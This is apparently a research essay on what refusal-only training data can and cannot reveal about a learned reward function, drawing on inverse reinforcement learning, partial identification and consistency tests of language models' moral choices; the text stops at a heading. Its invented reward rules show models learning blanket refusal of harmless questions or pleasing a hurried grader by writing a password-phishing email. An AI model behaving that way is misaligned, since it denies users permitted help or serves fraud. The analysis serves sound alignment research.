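Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 language models a consistency test that they could fail. The test covered five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, the model had to choose one of up to 100 sets of answers to all five questions. Moving toward a preferred answer on one question meant giving something up on another.

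Seror then compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 sets of random choices from the same menus. This follows *Are consumers rational?* by Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), who reversed the usual burden of proof by assuming that choices are random until the data show otherwise. Two models were more consistent than 99% of the random sets, seven were more consistent than 95%, and nine were more consistent than 90%.

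By chance alone, about two of the 39 models should have beaten 95%, so there is some evidence of stable preferences. But Seror couldn't distinguish the other 30 models from random choice even at the loosest threshold. Seror warns that the menus may have left out the answers a model would have preferred, which would make it look less consistent than it is.

In Seror's study, several models chose "Option 1" in every round. Because the contents of Option 1 changed each time, Seror could treat this as equivalent to choosing at random. A refusal-only dataset doesn't allow this check, because a demonstrator who refused out of habit and one who weighed the harm each time would leave the same record. Seror also left a round blank if a model refused three times, so a model that always refused would have produced no data to test.

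Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used pairs instead. They described violations of seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of principles. Coin flips would produce answers that fit a single ranking only about once in 416 sets, so the test has high power to detect random answers.

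When Wasson and colleagues treated the violation the model was more likely to choose in each pair as its choice, 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking, far more than chance would produce. But the model followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Just swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

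Averaging each model's choices across all its sets made four of the five models appear to have a clear ranking, but that ranking didn't match the one from any of the model's individual sets. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons could likewise learn an ordering that none of the original sets supports.

A ranking that fits one set of choices may also fail to predict new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. Improving an outcome should never make a model less likely to choose it. On average, only 59.5% of the comparisons met this condition across all seven versions, even though the models almost always picked the better version when shown two side by side. Letting the models reason first often helped, and raised the figure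 from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model. Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off to measure choice probabilities, so their results may understate how consistent the same models can be.

These failures show that no single stable ranking explains the choices, but a pass shows much less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose problems in a trained model, not as evidence that the model has a stable utility function. Wasson and colleagues likewise treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values, because a process with no moral content can also produce a ranking.

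*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training models to be more consistent by penalizing contradictions in their choices. This is appealing because the consistency axioms are exact, so once a model's choices satisfy them, no further test of the same data can show that the model is irrational. If the dataset contains only refusals, we therefore can't overcome the test's weakness by designing a better test, and would need different data.

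Andrews also stresses that the utility function behind consistent choices "could be terrible". A model that refuses everything and a model that helps with everything are both perfectly consistent. So are the three invented reward functions from the first section, including the two with unintended values.

A reward model can't fail this kind of consistency test. It scores each response with a single number, and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle, so its rankings for a given prompt never contradict one another. The same would be true of an untrained network with random weights.

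## Which reward functions remain consistent with refusal-only demonstrations?

A reward function is consistent with the refusals if a demonstrator who wanted the highest score could have given them. The refusals rule out a function that scores complying with the question about blowing up a house above refusing it, because that demonstrator would have complied. They don't rule out a function that gives every response to every prompt a score of zero, because refusing then scores as high as any other response.

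Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem from the start. Ng and Russell called it *degeneracy* in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behavior optimal. The zero function is always in that set, whatever the expert did (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018).

### Writing down the set

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe the consistent set as all the objectives that the expert may be optimizing. With one response per prompt, a reward function r is consistent with a refusal-only dataset if and only if

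r(x, refuse) ≥ r(x, y) for every covered prompt x and every response y.

The demonstrations place no condition on rewards for prompts they don't cover. Ng and Russell derived a more general condition for tasks with many steps, which requires the expert's action to lead to at least as much total reward, now and later, as any other action. If the conversation ends after one response, there is no later reward, and this condition reduces to the inequality above.

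We can build every reward function in this set by choosing scores one prompt at a time. For each covered prompt, we choose any score for refusing and give each of the other three responses the same score or a lower one. For each uncovered prompt, we choose any four scores. Each covered prompt therefore adds three inequalities, which constrain only its own four scores.

If the demonstrator always responds to a given prompt in the same way, one refusal imposes all three of the prompt's inequalities, and repeating the prompt adds nothing. Accordingly, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, found that the number of expert demonstrations needed depends on how rare the rarest covered situation is, not on how accurately we want to know the set of consistent reward functions. For example, if a prompt makes up one in a thousand demonstrations, about 3,000 demonstrations give a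 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Excluding the zero function requires an extra assumption. Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert gives every best response at least some of the time. A demonstrator who never complies must then consider complying strictly worse than refusing, so every penalty for complying has to be above zero. This rules out the zero function but still allows a penalty as small as 0.001.

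The assumption also doesn't rule out reward functions that favor overrefusal. Lazzati and colleagues observe that a reward function scoring the expert's action 0 and every other action −1 always fits. If we extend those scores to prompts the expert never saw, we get a function that prefers refusal on every prompt. It satisfies even the strict inequalities for every possible refusal-only dataset, so no further refusals can exclude it.

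### Which confusions matter

As the first section noted, ambiguity is harmless if it makes no difference to the intended use. To state this test exactly, Skalse and colleagues represent a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data that an expert with that reward would produce. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group. A use of the reward is a second function g, which takes a reward function and returns a result, such as the responses a chatbot should give. The use *tolerates* the ambiguity of the data if

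f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

The three invented reward functions from the first section are all in the same group, because each leads to a refusal on every harmful prompt. Mistaking one for another doesn't matter in a system that receives only harmful prompts and is free to refuse. It does matter in a general assistant, because the functions differ on the balloon question, and in a system whose developers have banned flat refusals, because they differ on the second-best response to the house question.

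Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a data source leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous as the source itself does. Rewording the refusals, or training a model on them and collecting that model's refusals, therefore can't distinguish between reward functions that fit the original refusals equally well unless the process adds information from elsewhere.

Skalse and colleagues also worked out what unlimited data of several kinds would determine about a reward function. Their results cover tasks with many steps, and the table below translates them to single responses, for prompts that occur in the data. "Noisy" means better responses are more likely but not certain, as in the choice formula from the first section.

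| Unlimited data about a prompt | What they determine | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score of every response | The whole reward function | Nothing |
| Noisy demonstrations | Differences between scores | A constant added to every response |
| Noisy pairwise comparisons | Differences between scores | A constant added to every response |
| Choices between gambles over responses | Relative sizes of those differences | A constant and the unit of measurement |
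| Error-free pairwise comparisons | The order of the responses | The sizes of the gaps |
| Demonstrations of the best responses only | Which responses are best | The order and scores of the rest |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward function than error-free ones because the error rate indicates the size of the reward gap between refusing and complying. An error-free judge would prefer refusing every time, whether the gap was 0.1 or 10.

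The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter when the consequences of a response are uncertain. Suppose refusing scores 0, a useful answer to an honest person scores 1, and one person in a hundred would misuse the answer. If misuse scores −50, answering scores 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 on average, which is better than refusing. If misuse scores −200, the average is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, which is worse than refusing. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues therefore warn that even error-free comparisons may not be enough to find the best behavior when outcomes involve chance.

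Refusal-only data count as the behavior of an optimal expert, which Skalse and colleagues found to be more ambiguous about the reward function than almost every other source they studied. They add that this ambiguity is usually acceptable if the only goal is to behave optimally in the same environment. For refusals, that would mean a system that only receives the kinds of prompts already in the data.

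### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The second row of the table suggests that a reward model can learn more from demonstrations by treating the demonstrator as noisy. An infallible demonstrator would always refuse, which leaves the other three responses unranked, but the frequencies of occasional lapses can be used to rank them. Suppose all four responses are equally likely by default and β is 1. If a demonstrator refuses the house question 90% of the time, partly answers it 7% of the time, lectures 2% of the time and complies 1% of the time, refusing must score ln(90/7) ≈ 2.6 points above the partial answer, and the partial answer must score ln(7/1) ≈ 1.9 points above complying.

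A refusal-only dataset contains no such lapses. Under the noisy formula, every response has some chance of occurring, so even the worst would eventually appear with unlimited data. A finite run of refusals shows only that other responses are rare. After 1,000 refusals of the same prompt and nothing else, we can be 95% confident that the chance of any other response is below 0.3%, which would mean that refusing scores at least 5.8 points above each alternative. A hundred times as many refusals would raise this minimum to 10.4 points, but wouldn't set a maximum or rank the alternatives.

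Even the minimum depends on the formula being accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an assumption about how preferences lead to behavior a *behavioral model*. They argue that no simple model will ever be completely right about people. If the makers of a dataset deleted every response that wasn't a refusal, anyone using the calculation above would mistake the deletions for a very strong preference. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic in some cases.

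Another way to allow for mistakes is to assume that the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible score is within a known range, as Lazzati and colleagues do in *Reward Compatibility*. For single responses, the shortfall is the best available score minus the score for refusing, averaged over the demonstrations. Suppose a reward function scores complying 2 points above refusing on 5 of 100 prompts, perhaps because those prompts were harmless and the demonstrator misread them, and scores refusing highest on the rest. The average shortfall is then 0.1, so the function is consistent if we allow a shortfall of up to 0.1, but not if we require perfect demonstrations.

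Allowing for error in this way is realistic, but it enlarges the set of consistent reward functions. Every function that fitted perfect demonstrations still fits, and functions that treat some refusals as mistakes now fit too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses a set of consistent reward functions for imperfect experts.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one, in which a smaller shortfall makes a reward function more compatible with the data. They do this partly because learning the exact set takes too much data when there are very many possible situations, unless we add further assumptions. Free-text prompts are an extreme case. However, the graded test doesn't help distinguish the intended reward function from one that rewards blanket refusal, because both have zero shortfall on the refusals.

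### What would have happened next

So far we have assumed that each conversation ends after one response. In a longer conversation, the response also affects what the user asks next, and a demonstrator might refuse because of how the conversation would continue after a different response.

For longer tasks, Skalse and colleagues found that rewards are almost unconstrained in situations the expert never reached, except that they can't be so high that the expert should have gone there. Suppose refusing the house question ends the conversation with a total of 0. A safe partial answer scores p and leads the user to ask which permit a demolition needs, and a good answer to that scores 5. Refusing is best only if p + 5 ≤ 0. A reward function can give the permit answer a high score, but it must then give the partial answer a negative score large enough to cancel it. This limit doesn't apply to the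 balloon question, because refusing to help with the house doesn't prevent anyone from asking about a balloon.

This calculation assumes that we know what the user would ask next. If the demonstrator always refused, nobody saw how users respond to a partial answer. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues handle this by defining two sets. The inner set contains the reward functions that make the expert's behavior best no matter what would have followed the untried actions. The outer set contains those that make it best for at least one possible outcome of those actions. The true set of consistent reward functions lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the data.

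Suppose that after a partial answer, either the conversation ends or the user asks about the permit. Three reward functions that differ only in their score for the partial answer then fit the refusal-only demonstrations differently. All three give refusing a total reward of 0.

| Score for the partial answer | Total if the conversation ends | Total if the permit question follows | Status of the reward function |
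|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 | −1 | In the inner set |
| −3 | −3 | 2 | In the outer set only |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | In neither set |

Lazzati and colleagues turned this into a practical check. Their algorithm takes a candidate reward function and reports whether it is almost certainly consistent, almost certainly inconsistent, or impossible to classify with the available data. They tested it on highway driving data, using candidate rewards that people could interpret.

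They also proved a negative result, in a section titled "A Bitter Lesson". If the only data come from an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation, every reward function in the inner set must give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in that situation. This is because we can't rule out that another action would have led to exactly the same future. In that case, the later rewards cancel out, and only the immediate rewards can explain the choice.

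When the action is always "refuse", the data can't confirm that valuing refusal as a way to prevent harm is consistent with the demonstrations, although this is a natural explanation of why people refuse. Consider a reward function that gives complying 1 point, because the user gets what they asked for, and subtracts 100 points if an explosion follows. Refusing, lecturing and partly answering all score 0, so refusing is valuable only as a way to prevent the explosion. This function is in the outer set but not the inner set, because refusals contain no evidence that complying would lead to an explosion. A function that simply awards points for refusing can be in the inner set, so the data can confirm that valuing refusal for its own sake is consistent.

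Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning from such data is close to plain imitation and has the same limitations. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, defended the method by calling the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A reward function that only reproduces the expert's choices has little of that advantage.

The solution is to find out what follows other actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if we know what follows one of these actions, and it differs from what follows the expert's action, the inner set includes a reward function that scores that action higher than the expert's. Suppose records showed that 5% of people who received instructions for an explosion went on to cause one. Complying would then have an expected total of 1 − 5 = −4, so refusing would be the better choice even though complying has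 the higher immediate score. The harm-based function would move into the inner set. The records can come from anyone, including people who acted badly, as long as they show what happens after someone complies.

This solution depends on scoring consequences separately, but the rule r(x, y) gives each response a single score that already includes its expected consequences. With one response per prompt, the inner and outer sets are therefore identical, and both consist of the reward functions that satisfy the original inequality.

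### When the users change

Reward functions that score consequences separately can predict the same behavior in the training data but give different scores when a developer uses them somewhere new. Suppose that after a partial answer about demolition, half of the users in the training data hire a contractor and half improvise. One reward function scores hiring 0 and improvising −4, and another scores hiring −4 and improvising 0. Both give the partial answer an average of −2, so they predict the same behavior. If 90% of users in another country would hire a contractor, the first function gives the answer an average of −0.4 and the second −3.6.

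Skalse and colleagues prove that the new average can be anything. To make it 10 in this example, we score hiring 13 and improvising −17. The average among the original users is still (13 − 17)/2 = −2, and among the new users it is 0.9 × 13 − 0.1 × 17 = 10. The same construction works for any action whose consequences have different probabilities in the new setting. Even if we knew the exact average value of every action in training, which is far more than refusals reveal, the average reward for those actions in the new setting would be unconstrained.

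Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. But we then have to assume that a response's score stays the same when its consequences change. If far more people in the new country would hire a contractor, a partial answer may deserve a better score there, but a fixed r(x, y) gives it the same score in both countries.

Skalse and colleagues observe that nothing can be guaranteed when the situations in a new environment are very different from those in the old one. Moving from harmful prompts to harmless ones is such a change, so the learned reward then depends mostly on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

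### Six values behind the same refusals

Skalse and Abate distinguish between inferring a reward to copy someone's behavior and inferring one to learn what the person values. Getting the reward right matters a great deal for the second purpose but may not matter for the first.

Here are six reasons for refusing the question about blowing up a house, each written as a rule for scoring responses.

- Avoid harm: a response scores higher the less harm people suffer, including harm from going without help.
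- Refuse for its own sake: refusing scores 0 and every other response scores −1.
- Avoid certain words: refusing scores highest if the prompt contains "blow up", "explosive" or another term on a list. Otherwise complying scores highest.
- Please the grader: the score is the approval of a hurried person who checks the responses. This person likes refusals of obviously dangerous requests and full answers to everything else.
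- Avoid blame: a response scores higher the harder it is to hold the developer responsible for what happens next.
- Keep answers short: every word costs a point, and a refusal takes five words.

All six reward functions can rank refusal highest on the house question, but "avoid harm" does so only if we assume that even the safe partial answer carries some risk. If advising people to hire a contractor prevented more accidents than a flat refusal, "avoid harm", the intended value, would contradict the demonstrations, while the other five would still fit them.

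The next table gives the response each rule would recommend for five new prompts. The example is invented, and its entries follow from the definitions and some assumptions about the prompts rather than describing any trained model.

| New prompt | Avoid harm | Refuse for its own sake | Avoid certain words | Please the grader | Avoid blame | Keep answers short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I blow up a balloon?" | Comply | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
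| A chemistry homework question about why some explosives are more stable than others | Comply | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | Partial | Refuse |
| A question about the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller | Comply | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Partial | Comply |
| A parent asks what to do after a child swallows a button battery | Comply | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Partial | Refuse |
| A request for a friendly email, in a bank's name, asking customers to confirm their passwords | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |

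A model rewarded under "Keep answers short" refuses the homework question but answers the one about the painkiller, because a dose takes fewer words than a refusal. Under "Avoid blame", it gives partial answers that send the person to a teacher, a pharmacist or the emergency services. The bank email is a way to steal passwords, but it contains no alarming words, so a hurried grader might take it for ordinary customer service.

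The six rules recommend conflicting responses to every prompt, including the harmful one. Two of the rules recommend writing the fraudulent email, so prompts the demonstrations don't cover are a problem for safety as well as for helpfulness. Testing only on harmless prompts could also give false reassurance, because "avoid harm" and "please the grader" recommend the same response to all four harmless prompts and differ only on the email.

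Further refusals can exclude some of these rules. If the demonstrator also refused to write the bank email, the rules based on words and on the grader's approval would no longer fit. Refusing to answer the painkiller question would exclude "keep answers short". But no refusal can exclude "refuse for its own sake", because every refusal is consistent with it.

Reward functions in the consistent set can lead to different behavior in a new setting, so Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that we need a criterion for choosing what to deploy when we have no further information. There are also more than six options to choose from, because if two reward functions put refusing first on every covered prompt, so does any weighted average of them.

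Suppose "avoid harm" gives a score of 3 to a full answer to the painkiller question, which states the dose, and 1 to a partial answer, which sends the person to a pharmacist. "Avoid blame" gives the full answer −4 and the partial answer 0. With equal weights, the full answer gets −0.5 and the partial answer 0.5, so the model should send the person to a pharmacist. If "avoid harm" has 80% of the weight, the full answer gets 1.6 and the partial answer 0.8, so the model should give the dose. Both mixtures fit every refusal that both original rules fit.

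## What do refusals imply about requests that no demonstration covers?

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues leave the expert's behavior unspecified in situations the expert never reaches, because an agent that copies the expert won't reach them either. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot, because its users choose the prompts and will ask the painkiller question whether or not anyone has shown the chatbot how to respond.

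Skalse and colleagues follow Manski in first finding the range of answers that the data alone allow, then working out how much each assumption narrows it. We could instead add assumptions until only one reward function fits.

### The range before any assumptions

Suppose the prompts in a refusal-only dataset make up 5% of a chatbot's traffic, and we want to know on what share of all traffic refusing is best. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, treats questions like this as problems of missing data. The share we want is a weighted average:

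share of all traffic = 0.05 × (share of covered traffic) + 0.95 × (share of uncovered traffic).

The refusals cover 5% of traffic and show that refusing is best on all of it. Refusing could be best on any share of the other 95%, from none to all, so it is best on between 5% and 100% of all traffic.

The demonstrations cover 5% of traffic and are all refusals, so the demonstrator's refusal rate across all traffic could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The width of that range, 95 percentage points, equals the share of traffic that no demonstration covers. If the demonstrator had refused half of the covered traffic and answered the rest, the range would run from 2.5% to 97.5%. When every demonstration is a refusal, covering more traffic raises only the minimum. Doubling the coverage would raise it to 10% and leave the maximum at 100%.

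Manski also shows how comparing groups can narrow a range. Suppose the dataset covers 5% of English traffic and 12% of French traffic, and we assume that refusing is best on the same share of traffic in both languages. Then that share must be at least 12% in English too. The comparison doesn't lower the maximum, because it is 100% in both languages.

A much stronger assumption is that uncovered prompts resemble covered ones, a version of what statisticians call *missing at random*. Under this assumption, the only possible answer is that refusing is best on 100% of traffic. The assumption is a bad one here because the dataset's makers picked its prompts for being harmful. Yet Manski points out that the data can't refute it, since it concerns only what is missing. He describes the general trade-off as a law: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

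Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, criticizes researchers who avoid this trade-off by switching to a question their data can answer. He compares them to a drunk who looks for a lost key under a lamppost because that is where the light is. Testing a reward model on new harmful prompts carries the same risk. The test can show very precisely that the model prefers refusing on such prompts, but it doesn't measure what the model prefers on the other 95% of traffic.

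### Assumptions on a harm scale

To see what we can infer from weaker assumptions, suppose every prompt has a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful). The balloon question scores 0.05 and the house question 0.9. The lowest-scoring prompt refused in the dataset is at 0.8, and the others are scattered above it.

The *refusal advantage* of a prompt is

g(x) = r(x, refuse) − the reward for the best other response to x.

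Refusing is best when g is positive. We assume that g depends only on a prompt's position on the scale and that the demonstrator refuses only when refusing is strictly best. Each refusal then shows that g is positive at that prompt's position.

Suppose that g never falls as harm increases. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, studied what can be inferred from assumptions of this kind about how outcomes respond to a treatment. For refusals, the assumption implies that g is positive everywhere above 0.8, including at points missing from the dataset. It doesn't determine the sign of g below 0.8, because a demonstrator who starts refusing at exactly 0.8 and one who refuses everything both satisfy it.

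We could also limit how fast g changes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses a limit like this to estimate how well a new policy would do in situations where the old policy never tried the same actions. Suppose g can change no faster than 10 points over the whole scale. Since g is above 0 at 0.8, it must be above −1 at 0.7 and above −7.5 for the balloon question. g still has no maximum, because its value at 0.8 could be any positive number.

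Khan and colleagues get both a minimum and a maximum because their data contain the actual outcomes, whereas a refusal reveals only the sign of g. The table shows what we could conclude about the balloon question if we also knew the size of g at one or two harmful points.

| What we know or assume | Possible values of g for the balloon question |
|---|---|
| Refusals only | Any |
| Refusals, and g never falls as harm increases | Any |
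| Refusals, and g changes by at most 10 points across the scale | Above −7.5 |
| The same rate limit, and g is exactly 2 at 0.8 | −5.5 to 9.5 |
| The same, and g never falls as harm increases | −5.5 to 2 |
| The same, and g is concave and exactly 3 at 1.0 | −5.5 to −1.75 |

Only the last row shows that refusing the balloon question is wrong. *Concave* here means that g rises less steeply as harm increases. Between 0.8 and 1.0, g rises 5 points per unit of harm, so it must rise at least that fast below 0.8, which makes it negative everywhere below 0.4. Manski's 1997 paper also considers functions that are both increasing and concave. Concavity wouldn't help without the sizes of g, because a flat line is also concave.

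Adding more unlabeled prompts between the balloon and the house wouldn't help either. Khan and colleagues show that, under a rate limit, points without data don't tighten one another's bounds, because the nearest relevant data already give a bound at least as tight. They also stress that the measure of distance has to come from knowledge of the subject, so we can't derive our harm scale from the refusals.

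A rate limit can make matters worse. In the earlier calculation with a noisy demonstrator, refusing scored at least 5.8 points above each alternative after 1,000 refusals of one prompt, and at least 10.4 points after 100,000. If that prompt is at 0.8 and g can change by at most 10 points across the scale, refusing scores best down to 0.22 after 1,000 refusals. After 100,000, it scores best everywhere, including for the balloon question. Anyone who thinks we should answer that question must reject either the rate limit or the noisy-demonstrator formula.

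Economists are familiar with this sensitivity to assumptions. In *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper analyzed data on gun laws in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois under assumptions that limit variation. They couldn't tell under some assumptions whether the laws raised or lowered crime, while under others they found that the laws increased some crimes and decreased others. They recommend reporting results under a range of assumptions, so that readers can see which conclusion depends on which assumption.

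### Why refusals can't rule out overrefusal

We don't need to test every possible assumption separately, because a general result covers them all.

A demonstrated refusal implies only that refusing is the best response to that prompt. So it is consistent with any reward function under which refusing is best for every prompt, including one that rewards refusal for its own sake. If our assumptions allow even one such function, no dataset of refusals alone can rule out overrefusal.

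The result lets us judge a proposed assumption quickly by checking whether it allows g to equal 1 for every prompt. This flat function never falls as harm increases, satisfies any limit on how fast g can change, and is concave, so those three assumptions can't rule out overrefusal even together. The assumption in the last row of the table is exempt from the result only because it uses the size of g's values, which refusals don't reveal.

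Someone might reply that blanket refusal is possible but very unlikely. That could be a sensible prior, but refusals can't make it any less likely. Blanket refusal predicts every refusal with certainty, so observing one either leaves its probability unchanged or raises it at the expense of reward functions that predicted something else. (This assumes that the choice of prompts carries no information of its own.)

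We can rule out r* in two ways. We can observe the demonstrator answering a harmless prompt, which r* can't explain if we trust the demonstrator. Or we can assume that g is negative for at least one prompt, for example because a developer judges that the system should answer the balloon question.

How much we need to trust the demonstrator depends on the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves a related result for people who make mistakes. Its proof uses a reward function that divides one point equally among the combinations of situation and action in the earlier demonstrations and gives zero to all others. This function always fits the earlier data. Suppose the earlier demonstrations covered 10 combinations, and a new demonstrator spends a fifth of the time on others. Under this function, the new demonstrator scores 0.2/10 = 0.02 below the maximum. We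 can therefore exclude the function only if we are confident that the new demonstrator's true shortfall is smaller than 0.02.

### Is it enough to know that most requests are harmless?

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, but this fact restricts the reward function only if we add the value judgment that harmless requests deserve an answer. The refusals provide no evidence for that judgment.

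Suppose we accept both and assume that at least 90% of traffic is harmless. Refusing is then best on at most 10% of traffic, so the range shrinks from 5–100% to 5–10%, which rules out blanket refusal. Manski notes that data can sometimes refute assumptions about a whole population, unlike assumptions about the missing part alone. If the refusals had covered 12% of traffic, they would have contradicted the 90% assumption.

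We still can't tell which uncovered prompts deserve a refusal, and the balloon question could be one of them. But it now helps to assume that g never falls as harm increases. If the most harmful 10% of traffic starts at 0.6 on the scale, refusing can't be best for anything below 0.6. We need both assumptions to show that the point where refusing becomes best is between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the balloon question.

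A reward model can't learn from refusals alone that people usually answer ordinary questions. Developers could build this information into the training objective. A reward model that starts from a pretrained language model may also have learned it already, because pretraining text contains many ordinary questions with helpful answers. But the information restricts the reward function only if the training method uses it.

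The result also depends on how the method uses the pretrained model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests treating that model as an example of worse behavior and choosing the reward function that most favors the demonstrators over it. This makes sense in the paper's arithmetic experiment, where each demonstrator knew how to use one of five tools. If the demonstrators only refuse and the pretrained model usually answers, the same rule favors reward functions that score refusals high and answers low.

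A learner might instead reason about why the dataset contains only harmful prompts. Someone who wanted a system to refuse everything could have used any prompts, so collecting harmful ones suggests that harm is the reason for refusing. I find this the most natural reading of such a dataset, but it depends on an assumption about how its makers chose the prompts. For example, a company that also wanted its system to refuse all medical questions might have started by collecting prompts about explosives.

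### Responding without knowing the sign

A system that doesn't know whether g is positive still has to respond. For such cases, Manski (2025) favors minimizing the maximum *regret*, which is the difference between the result of a choice and the best possible result.

Suppose a system receives many identical requests, and refusing them could be up to 3 points better than answering or up to 1 point worse. If it refuses a share q of them, its average regret could be as high as 3(1 − q) if refusing was right, or q if answering was right. To minimize its worst-case regret, the system should make these two amounts equal by refusing three quarters of the requests and answering the rest.

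Manski compares this to diversifying investments and argues that it avoids the gross errors of giving everyone the worse treatment. For a chatbot, it would mean refusing many harmless requests whenever the possible harm from answering seemed much larger than the possible benefit. The rule also needs limits on how good and how bad each response could be, which refusals don't provide.

### Explanations that fit only the observed choices

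Assumptions can also be so strong that no reward function satisfies them all. We may miss this if we check only the prompts that the demonstrations cover. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) found the same mistake in earlier tests of theories about how people choose.

Those tests checked whether a theory could explain each observed choice. De Clippel and Rozen argue that the theory must also allow a rule that matches the observed choices and picks something from every other possible menu. This added requirement matters for theories in which people choose in several steps. It makes no difference for someone who simply maximizes a preference, because any ranking that explains the observed choices can be applied to new menus.

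One such theory is *shortlisting*, in which a person first eliminates some options and then picks the best one left. Each step uses its own pairwise comparisons, which don't have to form a ranking. The following example keeps the structure of one in the paper's working version, de Clippel and Rozen (2020), *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, but replaces the letters with invented responses to the balloon question.

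| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| comply, partial | comply |
| partial, lecture | partial |
| comply, lecture | lecture |
| comply, partial, lecture, warning | comply |
| comply, partial, lecture, video | partial |
| comply, partial, lecture, diagram | lecture |

Shortlisting seems to explain all six choices. In the first step, the demonstrator eliminates the lecture if the menu includes a short warning, the full written answer if it includes a video, and the partial answer if it includes a diagram. In the second step, the demonstrator prefers the full written answer to the partial answer, the partial answer to the lecture, and the lecture to the full written answer, and prefers all three to a warning, a video or a diagram. On the menu with the warning, for example, the demonstrator eliminates the lecture and then chooses the full written answer over the remaining options.

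The theory rules out every choice from a menu with only complying, the partial answer and the lecture. The demonstrator chose each of these from some larger menu that also contained the other two, so none of the three can eliminate another in the first step. All three therefore reach the second step, where each loses to one of the others.

The same reasoning applies to any version of shortlisting that explains the six choices, so the data refute the theory. A test that looks only at the observed menus wrongly accepts it, even though no choice from the new menu is consistent with both the theory and the data. De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing shortlisting is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every dataset. Testing becomes easy if the data include every menu of two and every menu of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle, and the missing menu in this example is one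 of those.

An ordinary reward function can't fail in this way, because it scores every response to every prompt, so there is always a best response or a tie. Without further assumptions, refusal-only data allow all four responses as predictions for the balloon question. The comparison with menus is also imperfect, because De Clippel and Rozen's new menu contains options that the demonstrator had already chosen or rejected, whereas refusing to help with a balloon is a different act from refusing to help with a house. Choices about one restrict choices about the other only under assumptions that connect the prompts.

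Those assumptions can bring the problem back. Suppose we keep the rate limit of 10 points and the 100,000 refusals at 0.8, and add that answering the balloon question must beat refusing it by at least 1 point. A reward model with g equal to 10.4 at every covered prompt passes any check on those prompts. But for the balloon question, the rate limit requires g to be at least 10.4 − 7.5 = 2.9, while the added condition requires it to be −1 or lower. No reward function meets all of these conditions, and we would discover this only by checking them on prompts that the demonstrations don't cover.

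## What decides the learned reward when every label says "refuse"?

Training a reward model produces one reward function, even when very many fit the data. To see what determines which one, we can turn the refusals into pairwise comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry model from the first section. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to estimate playing strengths, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Reward models apply it to responses instead of players.

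### A gap that never stops growing

Suppose we pair each demonstrated refusal with a response that complies with the same prompt, and record the refusal as the winner. Let d be the score for refusing minus the score for complying. The model predicts that refusing wins with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded results. For n pairs with the same gap, this loss is

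L(d) = −n log σ(d) = n log(1 + exp(−d)).

Its slope is −n(1 − σ(d)). Since σ(d) is always below 1, the slope is always negative, and a larger gap always fits better.

| Gap d | Predicted chance that refusing wins | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no finite best estimate. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the labels. A label that records only which response won sets the target probability to 1, which the model can reach only with an infinite gap between the two responses' rewards.

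A single defeat would change this. If complying had won 1 of 100 pairs, the best estimate would be ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6.

### Ford's condition

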